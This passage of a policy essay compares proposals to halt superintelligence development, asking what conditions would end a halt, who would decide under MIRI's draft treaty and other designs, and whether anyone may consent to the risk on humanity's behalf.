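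The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the Statement "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in a comment that the Future of Life Institute published with it. He described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures. But under the Statement's wording, the prohibition must not end before both conditions hold, and nothing requires it to end once they do.

Scientific consensus on safety looks distant. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, in which 38% said that if AI came to outperform people at every task, there would be at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. If consensus meant that 90% of researchers put that chance below 10%, the share who do would have to rise from 62%. Even then the accepted danger would be very large, and Scher and colleagues note that other industries take strict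 precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. The Marketing AI Institute reported his conclusion that the world would need some officially approved place in which to build one, run by a group of governments that already control armies and police. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". MIRI's researchers more or less accept the prediction. Among the possible conditions for lifting their halt, they list a single AI project under global monitoring that proceeds with due caution. Their other suggested conditions are:

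- a strong field of alignment research with a record, over years, of solving its problems
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems

They add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability first. The longer list reflects how many problems superintelligence raises, but each addition makes it harder to complete. Governments have never solved unemployment, and a country that disliked the idea of superintelligence for other reasons could always point to an unfinished item.

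MIRI's proposal could also slow the research needed to meet its conditions, because it restricts work on AI methods as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues say they are "not excited" about this but think it necessary, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by about two-thirds every year. Their agreement would let people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, without monitoring. If methods kept improving at that rate, a fraction of one chip could do the work of all 16 after three years, and a home computer could after about four. Governments would then have to choose between monitoring people's homes and giving up on enforcement.

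MIRI responds to Barnett's prediction of a police state by proposing to restrict the work of a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists, so that nobody has to watch everyone else. Officials would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Critics who prefer slow development under international control reply that alignment researchers learn most from working on the most capable systems they can safely study. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that officials could authorise particular training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Whether that would meet the critics' objection depends on how often officials would approve such runs.

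### Who would decide

Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty would let a council of 15 countries change the limits on computing power by majority vote, so eight governments could loosen the rules on weaker systems. Lifting the ban on superintelligence would require an amendment, which any member could block by objecting. If 150 countries joined and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, there would be a 22% chance that none objected. At 2% each, the chance would be 5%. Governments influence one another, so agreement might be easier in practice, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not taken effect after 30 years because a handful of the 44 countries whose approval it requires have not given it.

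A country could withdraw from the draft treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would not escape the ban by doing so. It would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and *If Anyone Builds It* says other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against the country if it then tried to build superintelligence.

The later MIRI agreement needs far fewer signatures to change. Its Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, which decide by consensus, and a conference reviews the agreement every three years. The two governments could end the halt whenever both wanted to, though either could also prolong it. This makes a permanent ban less likely than if 150 governments had to agree unanimously, but it leaves the other countries with little say.

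Other supporters of a pause think a formal exit rule is irrelevant. One, replying on the forum to Bostrom's 2026 paper, argued that no realistic global pause would have a fixed length. It would end when the world agreed that AI was safe or agreed to take the risk. The second route would not require the proof of safety that Barnett thought impossible. An ageing population might reasonably choose a 5% risk over certain death. But a rule that waits for worldwide agreement still favours whichever side wants no change, and the same commenter wanted a successful pause to make further work on chips and algorithms taboo.

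Ord openly wants the kind of halt that worries Bostrom and Barnett, one that continues unless somebody acts. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because a pause implies that development resumes by itself, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He has not settled where to draw the line, and has considered a ceiling on what AI can do, a limit on how fast it may improve, and limits on using AI for AI research. He accepts that a moratorium could provoke a backlash, or leave many developers just below the limit and ready to race.

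Two other designs would make a specific body responsible for deciding when to pause or resume. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *New AI safety treaty paper out* (2025), proposes a treaty under which countries pause when AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judge the risks unacceptable. Other researchers suggest a halt for a fixed period, with an organisation set up at the start to specify, by the end of the halt, when development can safely resume.

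| Proposal | What would end the halt | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | At least scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not specified |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty | An amendment or a new treaty | Every member country |
| Scher and colleagues | Progress on alignment, misuse and other problems, with details still open | The United States and China together |
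| Ord's moratorium | A compelling case for lifting it | Society, with most of the world taking part |
| Fixed period | Conditions that a new organisation sets before the period ends | That organisation, then governments |

The fixed period is the best answer to Barnett, since governments would have to act to keep the halt going and an institution would have a duty to say what was missing. An extension would still be possible, as legislators or ministers overrode the end dates of the German and Californian halts. Under any design, the officials in charge would get more blame for a disaster than for a delay.

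### Whether anyone may take the risk for everyone

Häggström objects that Bostrom's 2026 paper counts only people alive today and "says not a word about consent". He imagines offering the average person a life of 1,000 years in exchange for some chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030, and expects that person to refuse a 95% risk, a 20% risk and probably even 1%. By Bostrom's simplest calculation, which compares the 1,000 years with the 40 years people have left, the highest acceptable risk would be 96%.

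Häggström's 1% is a guess about what people would say, but risk aversion alone cannot explain a gap that wide. People might also doubt the promise, distrust whoever made it, or care about their children and the survival of humanity. Defenders of Bostrom's method could say people are confused about what they really want. Häggström considers this paternalistic and rejects it when a longer life comes with a large chance that everybody dies.

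Requiring everyone on Earth to agree to building superintelligence would amount to a blanket prohibition, which even Häggström thinks is "a bit much". He asks instead for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. Ord similarly thinks it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building superintelligence if less than half of humanity wanted it, and that neither Silicon Valley nor the West should decide before most of the world has seriously considered it.

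A majority test could plausibly be met. People in Asia, where most of humanity lives, tend to be more excited about AI than Americans and Europeans, and support would probably grow if AI started to cure major diseases. A majority could also vote for a gamble that most researchers thought reckless, which is presumably why the Statement on Superintelligence also calls for expert consensus.

A ban also raises a problem of consent, because people with terminal illnesses have not agreed to wait for possible cures. But withholding one is usually a lesser wrong than exposing people to a new danger without their consent, and most campaigners rely on that difference. Ord argues that anyone who wants to impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence.

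Habryka made a related criticism in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, arguing that a view that ignores future people should not guide society's decisions. Bostrom replied that governments spend little on the distant future and care relatively little about people in other countries, so real decisions rest on a narrower basis than his paper does. He wrote that governments might even be doing future generations net harm by borrowing heavily to pay for present spending. He added that his earlier work on the distant future was even further from how governments behave, and that he saw value in working out what follows from any serious moral theory.

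Habryka did not object to exploring a theory, but he complained that Bostrom's paper repeatedly moved from "if you believe this, then" to plain statements about what to do, such as the comparison with surgery. The complaint is fair, because readers could easily take the paper as advice. Neither man's argument establishes who has the right to decide, since a government can weigh everyone's interests correctly and still lack their permission.

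Later in the discussion, Bostrom returned to the fear he had expressed in 2023. Another participant had suggested that humanity might owe something to other civilisations, and that a careless species should not release an uncontrolled AI among them. Bostrom replied that speed might matter to those civilisations too, because it lowers the risk that humanity never builds superintelligence. He called his views on this "quite tentative", but they show that he was still concerned about this risk, which the paper's main calculation leaves out.

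### Those who do want it never built

Some campaigners do want the permanent ban that Bostrom fears. Stop AI, a small American protest group that has blockaded OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Its members argue that nobody could ever prove that a machine smarter than people would stay safe forever. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made a similar case in academic work. He argues that a superintelligence would have to avoid every fatal mistake for as long as it ran, and he compares the hope of building such a system to the search for a perpetual motion machine.

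If superintelligence can never be controlled, as some pause advocates argue, a permanent ban would sacrifice much less than Bostrom thinks, because nobody could have had the benefits of superintelligence for long. Making a pause permanent is a mistake only if safe superintelligence is possible. But the argument requires that no method of control will ever work, including methods that smarter people or better tools might discover, and researchers have studied the problem seriously for only about two decades. Someone who thinks control is probably impossible has a reason to support a long halt while research continues, rather than an irrevocable one.

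Others would keep a ban for reasons unrelated to whether AI can be controlled. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wrote in support of the Statement on Superintelligence that people want specific tools to cure diseases and strengthen national security. He asked whether AI also needed to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies". Evidence that superintelligence was controllable would not address this objection. Scher and colleagues regard such allies as an advantage and point out that people can support a halt without worrying about misaligned AI. These allies would help pass a ban but might still oppose lifting it after the problem that worried MIRI was solved.

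Only a minority of campaigners want a permanent ban, and David Manheim has argued that even supporters of a moratorium would not keep one they had come to think irrelevant. But under a treaty that can be amended only by unanimous consent, a single government that wanted a permanent ban could keep the ban on superintelligence in force for everyone else.
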